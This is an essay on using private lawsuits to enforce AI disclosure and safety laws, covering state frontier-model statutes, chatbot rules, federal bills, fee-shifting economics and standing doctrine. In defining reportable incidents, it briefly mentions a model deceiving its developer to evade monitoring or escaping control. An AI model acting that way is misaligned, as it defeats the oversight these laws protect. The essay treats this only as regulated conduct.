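# Private lawsuits as a way to enforce AI transparency and safety duties

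## AI disclosure duties and who may enforce them

Since 2024, several American states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to disclose information. Depending on the law, a company must publish its plan for preventing a catastrophe, report serious incidents to a government office, describe the data it used to train a model, or tell users they are talking to a machine. Some laws also require chatbot companies to maintain safety protocols for users in distress.

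Government lawyers usually enforce AI disclosure duties. In the American states this is most often the attorney general, who investigates a breach, sues and collects a penalty for the public. American legislatures have also long allowed private people to bring some kinds of cases and arranged payment for them or their lawyers. Private suits of this kind already enforce laws on water pollution, disabled access, warnings about toxic chemicals and fraud against the government. People disagree about whether they would do any good for AI. A private lawyer may find violations that an overstretched state office never looks for, but may also prefer the violations that are easiest to prove, such as a missing date on a web page, and collect a fee for each one without making anybody safer.

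### Enforcing a duty and compensating an injury

A *private right of action* lets private parties, and not only the government, sue over violations of a statute. A legislature can grant this right, refuse it or stay silent, in which case courts decide whether it exists. The legislature may grant it to anyone or only to people harmed by the violation.

A chatbot company might ignore a law requiring it to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and a teenager might harm himself after talking to the chatbot. If his parents sue for money, the damages measure what the family suffered, and the family keeps them. Many such lawsuits need no AI statute, because ordinary negligence and product liability law already lets injured people sue.

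If a developer never publishes the safety plan the law requires, no particular person has lost anything, so a suit over the missing plan can only ask a judge to order publication (an *injunction*) or to make the company pay a penalty to the state. A case like this, brought by a private party to make a defendant obey a public law, is a *citizen suit*. The standard example is the federal Clean Water Act, which lets a local group sue a factory that discharges more pollution than its permit allows. Any penalty goes to the US Treasury.

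A plaintiff therefore gains no money by winning a citizen suit, so legislatures have found other ways to make suing worthwhile. Each side in an American court normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose, but a *fee-shifting* rule makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers. *Statutory damages* give the plaintiff a fixed sum per violation without proof of loss. In a *qui tam* suit, a private person, the *relator*, sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of what the government recovers. The best-known law allowing such suits is the federal False Claims Act, which targets fraud on public money. None of the AI laws described below allows citizen suits or qui tam suits.

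Much of the discussion in Washington about holding AI companies responsible in court concerns compensation. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But a liability suit starts after the damage, and Eastland found few precedents on whether the developer or the customer pays when an AI agent, a model that acts on its own in other computer systems, causes harm. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether AI companies have any legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Disclosure duties are meant to let a regulator or an attentive reader notice problems before they cause damage.

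### Five kinds of duty

The heaviest duty falls on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models. They must publish and follow a *safety framework*, which states how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of these laws. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 (*Public Act 104-0538*) reuse much of its wording. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though some of the Illinois duties begin a year later.

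In New York, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must have a framework, which has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of the company's internal use of its models. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident causes death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,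 or evaded control.

The developer writes much of the rule that the state then enforces against it. Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a framework, but hardly anyone outside the company can see when it ignores that framework, which is presumably the violation most worth catching. Illinois tries to address this by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. California and New York have no comparable requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

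The same three laws require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. In New York, these include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report. California gives them 15 days, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger.

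New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The public instead gets an anonymized, aggregated summary once a year, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public may also submit reports. The New York office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. At the federal level, the Trump administration's AI task force declared on October 9, 2026 that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but Eastland notes that the task force did not specify the consequences.

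Laws that make companies describe their models or training data apply more broadly. New York requires every frontier developer, large or not, to publish a short report with each new model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and what outside evaluators did. Any developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

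California's AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a high-level summary of its training data, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law has no size threshold. The EU AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

The EU AI Act is also the broadest law on telling people when they are dealing with AI. Companies must design conversational systems to make this clear to users, and must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. People who spot a violation can complain to a national authority, but the Act itself gives them no right to sue. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the legislature has since replaced, also required notices to consumers. Only the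 attorney general could enforce them, and the law ruled out private suits.

California's SB 243 requires disclosure and safety protocols for companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and something like friendship. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* summarizes the duties. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human, and must have protocols against harmful content, including referrals to crisis services for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. They must periodically remind users known to be minors that they are talking to a machine, and must take measures to keep sexually explicit content from those users. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

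Penalties and enforcers vary more than the duties do:

| Duty | Law | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | California: $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general |
| Report critical incidents | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | All frontier developers | The same, but only for large developers | Attorney general |
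| Describe training data | AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | None named | None named |
| Describe training data | EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| Tell users about AI or AI-made content | EU AI Act | Providers and professional users | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for all but small firms | National authorities |
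| Keep chatbot safety protocols | SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher, plus lawyers' fees | Injured individuals |

The state fines on frontier developers are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer right at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the first version of New York's act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the legislature cut these to $1 million and $3 million to come closer to California's law.

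All three penalty sections apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still provide the incident reports, and in New York the launch report too, but faces no fine under the penalty section if it doesn't. *California SB 53* (2025), in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

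### Where private people can already sue

Legislatures have reserved enforcement of frontier-model duties for the attorney general but have been more willing to let individuals sue over chatbots. The penalty section of New York's RAISE Act, now codified and reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, empowers the attorney general to sue, and the act's next subdivision rules out any reading that would "establish, authorize or create a private right of action". In Illinois, only the attorney general may sue for the penalty, and a separate clause denies a private right of action. The money goes into a fund that the attorney general's office controls, so an outsider who found the violation gets no share.

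These bars apply only to suits over violations of the AI statutes. New York and Illinois both provide that the new duties do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. Someone injured by a model can therefore still sue for negligence, and could try to use the developer's failure to keep a promise in its framework as evidence of carelessness. New York's drafters seem to have expected such suits, since the act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

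California's SB 53 is less clear about whether private parties can sue. Its penalty clause, in Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lets only the attorney general recover the civil penalty, but unlike the New York and Illinois laws, it does not expressly rule out a private right of action. This could matter because California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices in general. Courts let plaintiffs sue under that law over violations of other laws, even ones that create no private right of action, unless the legislature has clearly barred such suits. A lawyer could argue that SB 53 does not clearly bar them.

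A private plaintiff would gain little, though. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the plaintiff must have lost money or property and can win an injunction and restitution, but no damages or penalties. Few people lose money because a safety framework is missing. The argument matters more in practice for AB 2013, which specifies no enforcer or penalty, so anyone who wants to enforce it, including the attorney general, has to use another law.

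SB 53 gives an express right to sue to one group, employees whom a developer punishes for raising safety concerns. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a private right of action with fee-shifting. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a court can grant only injunctions and attorney's fees. The employee therefore receives no damages and no share of any penalty. The suit also protects the employee's freedom to speak but does not enforce the framework itself. Illinois' new act also forbids retaliation and leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in place.

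SB 243 goes furthest by letting a person who suffers an actual injury from a violation sue for an injunction, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and lawyers' fees. The injury requirement resembles that of a compensation suit, but the $1,000 minimum and the fees make it possible to bring a case whose provable loss would never cover a lawyer's time.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a chatbot operator owes its duties to a particular user, who can be harmed and can describe the harm, while a frontier developer owes its framework to the public at large. Frontier duties therefore have no obvious plaintiff, and a legislature that wanted private enforcement would have to create one by authorizing citizen suits or bounties. The three states with frontier laws have so far chosen not to do this.

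### Bills in Congress

Some proposals in Congress would let more people sue, and others would override the state laws. As far as news coverage shows, Congress had enacted none of the bills and drafts below by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and must be reintroduced to be considered again.

The most recent proposal for wider liability is a discussion draft that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on October 7, 2026. Targeted News Service gives its title as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft is meant to settle when developers are liable for harm that their agents cause, and would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Members circulate discussion drafts for comment before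 introducing a bill, and Trahan does not appear to have introduced this one. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Other proposals would open the courts in their own ways:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as described by Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
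- The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, so that victims could bring product-liability claims. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* quotes Durbin on the theory behind it: the threat of suits by victims will push companies to design for safety.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would give a private right of action to people whose rights under the act a company violates, including through algorithmic discrimination. In August 2026 Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced and no further.

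All of these would help people who have suffered a wrong themselves, but none would let someone who was not harmed sue a developer for failing to publish a framework or report an incident. A federal law could therefore create a private right of action without changing who can enforce disclosure duties.

*Preemption*, the power of federal law to displace state law, could change more. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that the draft's language could override all three state frontier laws. In exchange, the draft would impose similar duties nationwide. Large developers would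 have to publish and follow plans against catastrophic risks, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. Those that failed to do so would face civil penalties and injunctions (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The draft would also add the states' bans on retaliation against whistleblowers to federal law.

The immediate loss to private enforcement would be small, because those three laws offer outsiders so little. The main thing at risk would be California's whistleblower suit, and whether it survived would depend on what the federal replacement allowed. SB 243 looks safer because it regulates how companies operate chatbots, while the draft targets laws on the *development* of AI. Defendants would surely dispute where development ends and operation begins.

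Senate texts go further on both counts. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. An earlier discussion draft, Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, also includes a duty of care. It would preempt some state rules but let states give greater protection, and its general savings clause may leave ordinary state consumer law largely intact, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* explains that the Blackburn draft would also create a private right of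 action and make developers share liability with the businesses that deploy their systems.

By September 17, 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The executive branch has opposed state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

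## Why anyone would sue: fees, penalties and bounties

A right to sue under federal or state law changes nothing unless someone finds it worth using. Without payment, a resident who sued to make a frontier developer publish its safety framework would bear the full cost of the suit but share the benefit with everyone else, so most residents would sensibly wait for someone else to sue. The method of payment a legislature chooses strongly influences which cases lawyers bring.

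### Four kinds of payment

Under fee-shifting, the winning lawyers' payment depends on the hours they worked. They earn as much for a hundred hours spent proving that a company left a date off its web page as for a hundred hours proving that it hid a dangerous fault in a model.

Statutory damages grow with the number of violations. If a law sets damages at $1,000 per violation, a chatbot operator that omitted a required notice from 50,000 conversations might owe $1,000 or $50 million, depending on what the court counts as a violation. Neither figure depends on how many users the missing notice misled.

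Some laws give the plaintiff a share of the penalty. California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, gives a successful private plaintiff a quarter of it. The legislature's penalty scale therefore affects which violations plaintiffs look for. They earn more by finding serious violations if judges set penalties by seriousness, but if every violation carries about the same penalty, they do better to find many small ones.

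Qui tam rewards come closest to tying payment to harm. Under the False Claims Act, relators usually receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, and the recovery starts from the money the government lost. A relator therefore gains more by exposing a large fraud than a small one. Legislatures would find this hard to copy for most AI disclosure duties. A state loses no money when a developer fails to publish a framework, so the legislature would have to set a dollar amount for the violation itself.

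### Fees mostly run one way

Many American fee statutes are worded to treat both sides alike. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work, lets a judge award a reasonable fee to whichever party prevails. In practice, plaintiffs collect fees far more easily because of how the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that wording in *Christiansburg Garment Co. v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1978). The commission, a federal agency, had sued a clothing company over a worker's complaint of racial discrimination. It lost because her complaint was no longer pending when Congress gave the agency power to sue, and the company sought its legal fees from the agency.

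The Court held that a winning plaintiff ordinarily gets fees, but a winning defendant gets them only if the suit was "frivolous, unreasonable, or without foundation". It rejected the company's argument that winning defendants should collect on the same terms as winning plaintiffs, and the commission's argument that they should collect only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. The justices favored plaintiffs because Congress chose them to enforce an important policy and because a defendant who loses has broken federal law. They also warned trial judges not to call a claim unreasonable merely because it failed, since that would deter anyone without an airtight case.

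Judges set the fee by multiplying the hours that the lawyers reasonably spent by a reasonable hourly rate. Lawyers call the product the *lodestar*. The U.S. Supreme Court has refused to let judges increase it to make up for the risk of losing and going unpaid. California's courts allow such an increase, called a *multiplier*, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004). The trial judge in that case multiplied a lodestar of $329,620 by 2.25 to get about $742,000, then added roughly $21,000 for later work without a multiplier, for a total of $762,830.

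### Who counts as having won

A defendant can often deny the plaintiff a court victory by giving in. If a developer posts its missing framework a week before trial, the plaintiff has what she wanted but no judgment. For years nearly every federal appeals court treated such a plaintiff as a winner, and so eligible for fees, if her suit had brought about the change, a rule called the *catalyst theory*. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this by five votes to four in *Buckhannon Board & Care Home, Inc. v. West Virginia Department of Health* (2001). The operator of an assisted-living home had challenged state requirements under federal housing and disability law, and the state legislature changed them before any court ruled. The majority refused fees because no court had ordered the change. Babich, who directed an environmental law clinic at Tulane University at the time, wrote in *Fee Shifting After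 Buckhannon* (2002) that the decision sharply limited fees under the citizen-enforcement provisions of federal laws.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Lackey v. Stinnie* in February 2025. Virginia drivers had challenged a state law that suspended their licenses over unpaid court fines. In December 2018 a judge issued a *preliminary injunction*, a temporary order that lasts until trial. It protected the drivers for sixteen months, until the legislature repealed the law and left nothing to decide. The Court held, seven to two, that the drivers had not prevailed. To prevail, a plaintiff must win lasting relief, and a court order must make it last. A *consent decree*, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce, still counts. Justice Jackson pointed out in dissent that eleven federal appeals courts had accepted at least some preliminary injunctions as victories.

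The drivers warned that government defendants who were losing would change course at the last moment to avoid paying fees. The majority thought this could happen in only a few kinds of case, because a claim for damages survives a change in conduct, and even without a damages claim a court may continue unless the defendant clearly will not resume the conduct. Disclosure suits seem to be one of those kinds, because a plaintiff who wants only publication has no damages to claim, and a company that has just posted a document can plausibly promise to leave it up. Congress could avoid the problem with a fee clause like the one it wrote for freedom-of-information suits, which lets a plaintiff collect fees after the agency voluntarily changes its position.

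States may also follow their own rules, and California has kept the catalyst theory. In one case there, DaimlerChrysler had advertised a pickup truck as able to tow 6,400 pounds when it could safely tow only 2,000. Eighteen days after a group of buyers sued, the company offered every owner a refund or a replacement. The judge dismissed the suit because the buyers had nothing left to win, but still awarded fees to their lawyers. The judge did not believe DaimlerChrysler's claim that the employees handling the problem had not known of the suit when they made the offer.

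Supporters and opponents of the catalyst rule can both cite *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler Corp*. Owners received refunds, replacements, service contracts and coupons worth more than $15 million. But two public agencies had contacted the company before the buyers sued. Chin objected in his dissent that the plaintiffs had filed a seven-page complaint and received an award of $762,830, most of it for work unrelated to the underlying suit.

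The California Supreme Court responded by tightening the rule. To collect fees without a judgment, a plaintiff must show that the suit caused the change, that it had legal merit and that she made a reasonable attempt to settle before filing. Judges must ask whether she won by "threat of victory" or by "nuisance and threat of expense". The court sent the fee award back for reconsideration under the tightened rule. It admitted that it could not measure how often plaintiffs abuse a catalyst rule, or how often defendants take advantage when there isn't one.

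California's fee statute covers any suit that enforces an important public right and significantly benefits the public or a large group, whether or not the law the defendant broke has its own fee clause. A lawyer who found a way to sue over AB 2013, perhaps through the Unfair Competition Law, could therefore ask for fees even if the developer posted its training-data summary as soon as the complaint arrived.

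### The lawyer's arithmetic and the defendant's

A few symbols make the incentives easier to compare. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *D* the award, *s* the lawyer's share of the award, *F* the fees that the court would shift to the defendant and *C* the cost of litigating to judgment. A lawyer who works for pay will take a case to judgment when

*p*(*sD* + *F*) > *C*.

The defendant compares the price of a settlement with the price of fighting. If its own defense would cost *K*, it saves money by settling for any sum below

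*K* + *p*(*D* + *F*).

Suppose a state let anyone sue a developer for leaving the release date off a model's launch report, with fee-shifting but no damages, so *D* is zero. Litigating to judgment costs the plaintiff's lawyer $40,000, and the court would make the company pay the full amount if the plaintiff won. The plaintiff has an even chance of winning, because the date appears on another page and the judge may accept that as sufficient. The company's defense would cost $30,000.

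The lawyer can expect 0.5 × $40,000 = $20,000 from a trial that costs $40,000, so the case is not worth taking to trial. But the company expects to spend $30,000 + $20,000 = $50,000 if it goes to trial. If drafting and filing the complaint cost $2,000, an early settlement of $10,000 leaves the lawyer $8,000 ahead and saves the company $40,000, whether or not the missing date mattered to anyone.

In *Christiansburg*, the justices reasoned that a fee rule which pays only winners should not in itself encourage weak claims. The arithmetic supports this for cases that go to judgment. If the fee only covers the cost of litigating, *pF* is less than *C* whenever *p* is less than one, so a lawyer paid by fees alone loses money on average even with a strong case. A multiplier of 2.25 raises the expected fee in the example to $45,000, which makes the case worth trying. But the justices' reasoning does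 not cover settlements, which can pay for a claim that would lose money in court.

A well-advised company might refuse to settle, expecting the lawyer to drop the case rather than lose $20,000. But if answering the complaint costs $12,000, a $10,000 settlement is still cheaper. The lawyer's threat to continue also becomes more believable as the case goes on, because the money already spent is gone either way, while a victory would still bring the full $40,000. Once the lawyer has spent the first $20,000, finishing the case costs less than the $20,000 the lawyer can expect from it.

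A company that expects many such suits may fight the first few at a loss to discourage the rest, but a small firm that expects only one has no reason to. The small developers that AB 2013 covers would therefore be easier targets than the leading laboratories.

If a filing costs $2,000, the lawyer breaks even when one defendant in five pays $10,000. If software that finds the missing dates and drafts the complaints cuts the cost to $200, one in fifty is enough. Defendants can automate too, and settlements should shrink as answering a complaint gets cheaper. But if an answer costs $1,000 and a filing costs $200, a $900 settlement still leaves both sides better off.

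The sums are very different when a developer publishes a framework and secretly ignores it. Suppose proving this costs $500,000 and succeeds one time in four. Fees alone give the lawyer an expected $125,000, so no lawyer working for pay would sue. If the lawyer also receives a tenth of a $20 million penalty, the expected payment rises to 0.25 × ($2 million + $500,000) = $625,000, which is more than the case costs. Under New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation, a tenth of the penalty raises the expected payment to only $150,000. Even a lawyer who kept the whole million could expect just $375,000. A bounty attached to the present fines would not pay for an investigation this hard, unless an employee came forward with evidence that made the case cheaper and more likely to succeed.

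### Too much enforcement or too little

Lawyers may profit from suits that are a waste for society, and there may be no money in suits that are worth bringing. Economists have argued about this at least since 1974, when Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed letting private firms enforce even the criminal law and keep the entire fine when they won. Klerman explains that their main concern was corruption, since public officers may take bribes, while an enforcer who receives the fine has no reason to accept less. Under their proposal, an enforcer who lost would have to pay the defendant's legal costs. American one-way fee rules lack this safeguard, and adding it would raise the lawyer's expected costs by $15,000 in the missing-date example.

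Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that private firms would enforce too much. Suppose each violation does $10,000 of harm. Catching every violator would be expensive, so the state catches one in ten and fines each of them $100,000. A would-be violator still expects to pay $10,000. Private enforcers, however, would collect $100,000 for every violator they caught. More of them would enter the business until the average cost of a conviction rose to the level of the fine, and together they would catch more violators, at greater expense, than the state wanted.

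The problem disappears when violations are obvious. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, so the fine need only cover the harm and the cost of enforcement. A missing safety framework is just as obvious, so a legislature has no reason to offer a bounty large enough to pay for an investigation. A company that secretly ignores its framework is harder to catch, so the reward needs to be much larger. The state laws set the same maximum penalty for both violations.

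Landes and Posner also explain why private suits might concentrate on technical noncompliance. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so their rules almost always forbid some conduct that nobody meant to ban. Public officials soften these rules by ignoring harmless breaches, as when police overlook minor traffic offenses or building inspectors pass over some code violations, but private enforcers sue whenever they expect to profit. If enforcement rights went to whoever claimed them first, people would file complaints with little detail against large corporations and wait for someone with investigative skill to buy the claims.

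But they compared private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and acknowledged that this does not prove real agencies do better. Lemos and Minzner (2014) point out that public lawyers like large recoveries too. An attorney general whose office controls the penalty money, as in Illinois, also has a financial reason to bring cases, but can still leave trivial ones alone.

Private enforcement can produce too many lawsuits or too few, because a plaintiff deciding whether to sue weighs her own costs and gains but leaves out the costs she imposes on others and the suit's effect on how other companies behave. *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell, 1997) argues that this gap distorts decisions about suing, settling and spending on trials. *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell, 1982) showed that the social gain from a suit may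 be larger or smaller than the plaintiff's. The missing-date suit pays the lawyer $8,000 but uses up legal work on both sides and prevents almost no harm. A suit proving that a developer secretly ignores its framework might make every other developer follow its own framework, but no lawyer working for pay would take the case if fees were the only payment.

### Why legislatures choose private suits

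Politicians have their own reason to prefer private suits. The political scientist Sean Farhang, in *The Litigation State* (2010), calls these suits a critical component of American regulatory capacity (quoted in Clopton 2018). In Farhang's account, members of Congress know that the president's appointees will run the agencies that enforce their laws. If they expect a hostile president, they may prefer to rely on private plaintiffs, whom no president can order to stop. According to Engstrom, laws that rely on private suits became more common from the late 1960s, a period when Democratic majorities in Congress often faced Republican presidents.

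Private suits also cost the legislature very little. An agency needs salaries every year, while fee-shifting makes losing defendants pay the plaintiffs' legal fees. *Private Enforcement* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, 2013) connects the growth of private enforcement to American culture, history and political institutions, so private suits may work differently in countries with stronger bureaucracies. Landes and Posner explain small agency budgets as a way to keep enforcement below the level that a profit-seeking firm would choose. Private plaintiffs undo that restraint if it is deliberate, but they fill a real gap if the legislature merely lacks the money or the will to pay for more enforcement.

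Farhang's account fits the state AI laws reasonably well. Democrats controlled the legislature and the attorney general's office in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier laws, so legislators had little reason to distrust the attorneys general who would enforce them. The account does not establish whether those offices have enough staff to check ten-topic safety frameworks against what laboratories do.

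### What the model predicts

If lawyers respond to money in roughly this way, suits should follow ease of proof and the cost of defense more closely than they follow harm, except where the payment itself depends on harm. The records of existing laws can test this in several ways:

- Where plaintiffs receive only fees or fixed sums, suits should cluster on violations that a lawyer can prove from a desk, while hidden violations go unchallenged even when they are serious.
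- Settlements in those cases should stay near what the defendant would spend on its defense, and vary little with the seriousness of the violation.
- When finding violations and filing complaints get cheaper, lawyers should file more suits, including over weaker claims, and against small defendants that cannot afford to fight.
- Where the reward grows with the loss, there should be fewer and larger cases, and more of them should rest on inside information.

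The model leaves out plaintiffs who do not sue for profit. A group funded by donations may bring a case at a loss because it cares about the river or the children involved, and fee-shifting lets it bring more cases on the same budget. Also, if a law makes companies publish the measurement that shows the damage, a lawyer looking for the easiest case to prove will often find one that involves harm.

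## Who is allowed to sue: injury, state courts and arbitration clauses

Even if Congress let any citizen sue a developer that failed to publish its safety framework, and set the fees high enough to attract lawyers, federal judges would dismiss many of the suits. Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts decide only "Cases" and "Controversies", which the U.S. Supreme Court reads as requiring *standing*: the plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the court can remedy. Congress cannot waive this requirement. State courts follow their own rules, some of them much looser, but an arbitration clause in a chatbot's terms of service can keep a user out of both federal and state court.

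### Injury, causation and remedy

The modern test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the government's wildlife officials before funding projects that might threaten a species. The Interior Department had decided that the requirement did not apply abroad, and conservation groups sued under a clause that lets "any person" enforce the act. Two of their members swore that they had visited threatened habitats overseas and meant to go back, but neither had definite plans.

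To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that affects her personally and has happened or is about to happen. The defendant must have caused it, and a ruling in her favor must be likely to remedy it. In Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992), environmental groups challenged a rule that exempted federal projects abroad from consultation about endangered species. The Supreme Court held that their members' plans to return "some day" to the places affected did not show an imminent injury. The groups also argued that the Endangered Species Act's citizen-suit clause gave everyone a right to have the government follow the consultation procedure. The majority replied that a complaint a plaintiff shares with the whole public is not a case, and that Congress could not make it one without giving the courts the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out.

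People who live near a source of pollution can have standing to sue without proving that it harmed the environment. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (2000), a South Carolina company had exceeded its permit's limit on mercury discharges 489 times in eight years. The trial judge found no resulting harm to the environment, but standing depends on injury to the plaintiff. Kenneth Lee Curtis, who lived half a mile from the plant, wanted to fish and swim in the river, as he had as a teenager, but stayed away because he feared it was polluted. The Supreme Court held that a reasonable fear that changed how neighbors used the river was a sufficient injury.

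The company also argued that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek penalties, because the money would go to the US Treasury. The Court disagreed, because a penalty discourages the polluter from continuing, which helps the people downstream even if they receive none of the money. A legislature could therefore direct AI fines to the government and still let an injured plaintiff sue for them in federal court. The violation would have to be ongoing when the plaintiff sues, since *Steel Co.* (1998) had ruled out private suits for penalties over wholly past violations. A developer's continuing failure to publish a required framework would qualify, but an incident report filed three weeks late probably would not.

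### When missing information is an injury

Withholding a document does not harm neighbors the way pollution does, so a disclosure suit needs another kind of injury. The Supreme Court recognized one in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). Two advocacy groups wanted the records of a bar association committee that vetted candidates for federal judgeships, and they relied on a law that opens the records of government advisory committees. The Court held that being refused the records gave the groups standing to sue, but they lost because the law did not cover that committee.

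*Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) extended the idea to voters. The commission had decided that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, was not a "political committee" and so did not have to disclose its donors and spending. The Court let a group of voters challenge that decision because they could not get information that would help them judge candidates and that they believed the law made public. Millions of other voters lacked the same information, but the majority held that a widely shared injury still counts if it is concrete.

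Later cases made a concrete injury harder to show. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a website had published a false profile of a man, describing him as wealthy, married and well educated. The Court held that violating a statute does not automatically injure the person it protects. It gave the example of a wrong zip code, which is unlikely to harm anyone.

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) applied the concrete-injury requirement to a class of 8,185 people. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had checked consumers against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers by comparing only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell to him. TransUnion had sent the false alerts to outside businesses for 1,853 class members during the period at issue, and the Court let them recover because the harm resembled defamation. It rejected the claims of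 the other 6,332, whose alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files, and compared those alerts to an insulting letter that the writer never sends.

The class also had a disclosure claim, which comes closer to the AI duties. When consumers asked for their files, TransUnion left the terrorist alert out of the first mailing, then sent it separately without the required summary of their rights. The Court found that only Ramirez could sue over this. It gave three reasons for rejecting the argument that the rest had suffered an informational injury:

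- They had received the information, only in the wrong format.
- *Akins* and *Public Citizen* involved laws that open information to everyone, which the credit-reporting law does not.
- Nobody had shown any "downstream consequences", such as losing the chance to correct an error. There was no evidence that anyone but Ramirez had even opened the letters.

The standing requirement should stop some of the suits that critics of private enforcement fear most, such as a suit over a model's release date that a developer put on the wrong page. But standing depends on whether the plaintiff was hurt, not on how dangerous the violation was, so it can also stop a suit over a safety test that a developer promised and never ran.

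### Appeals courts and testers

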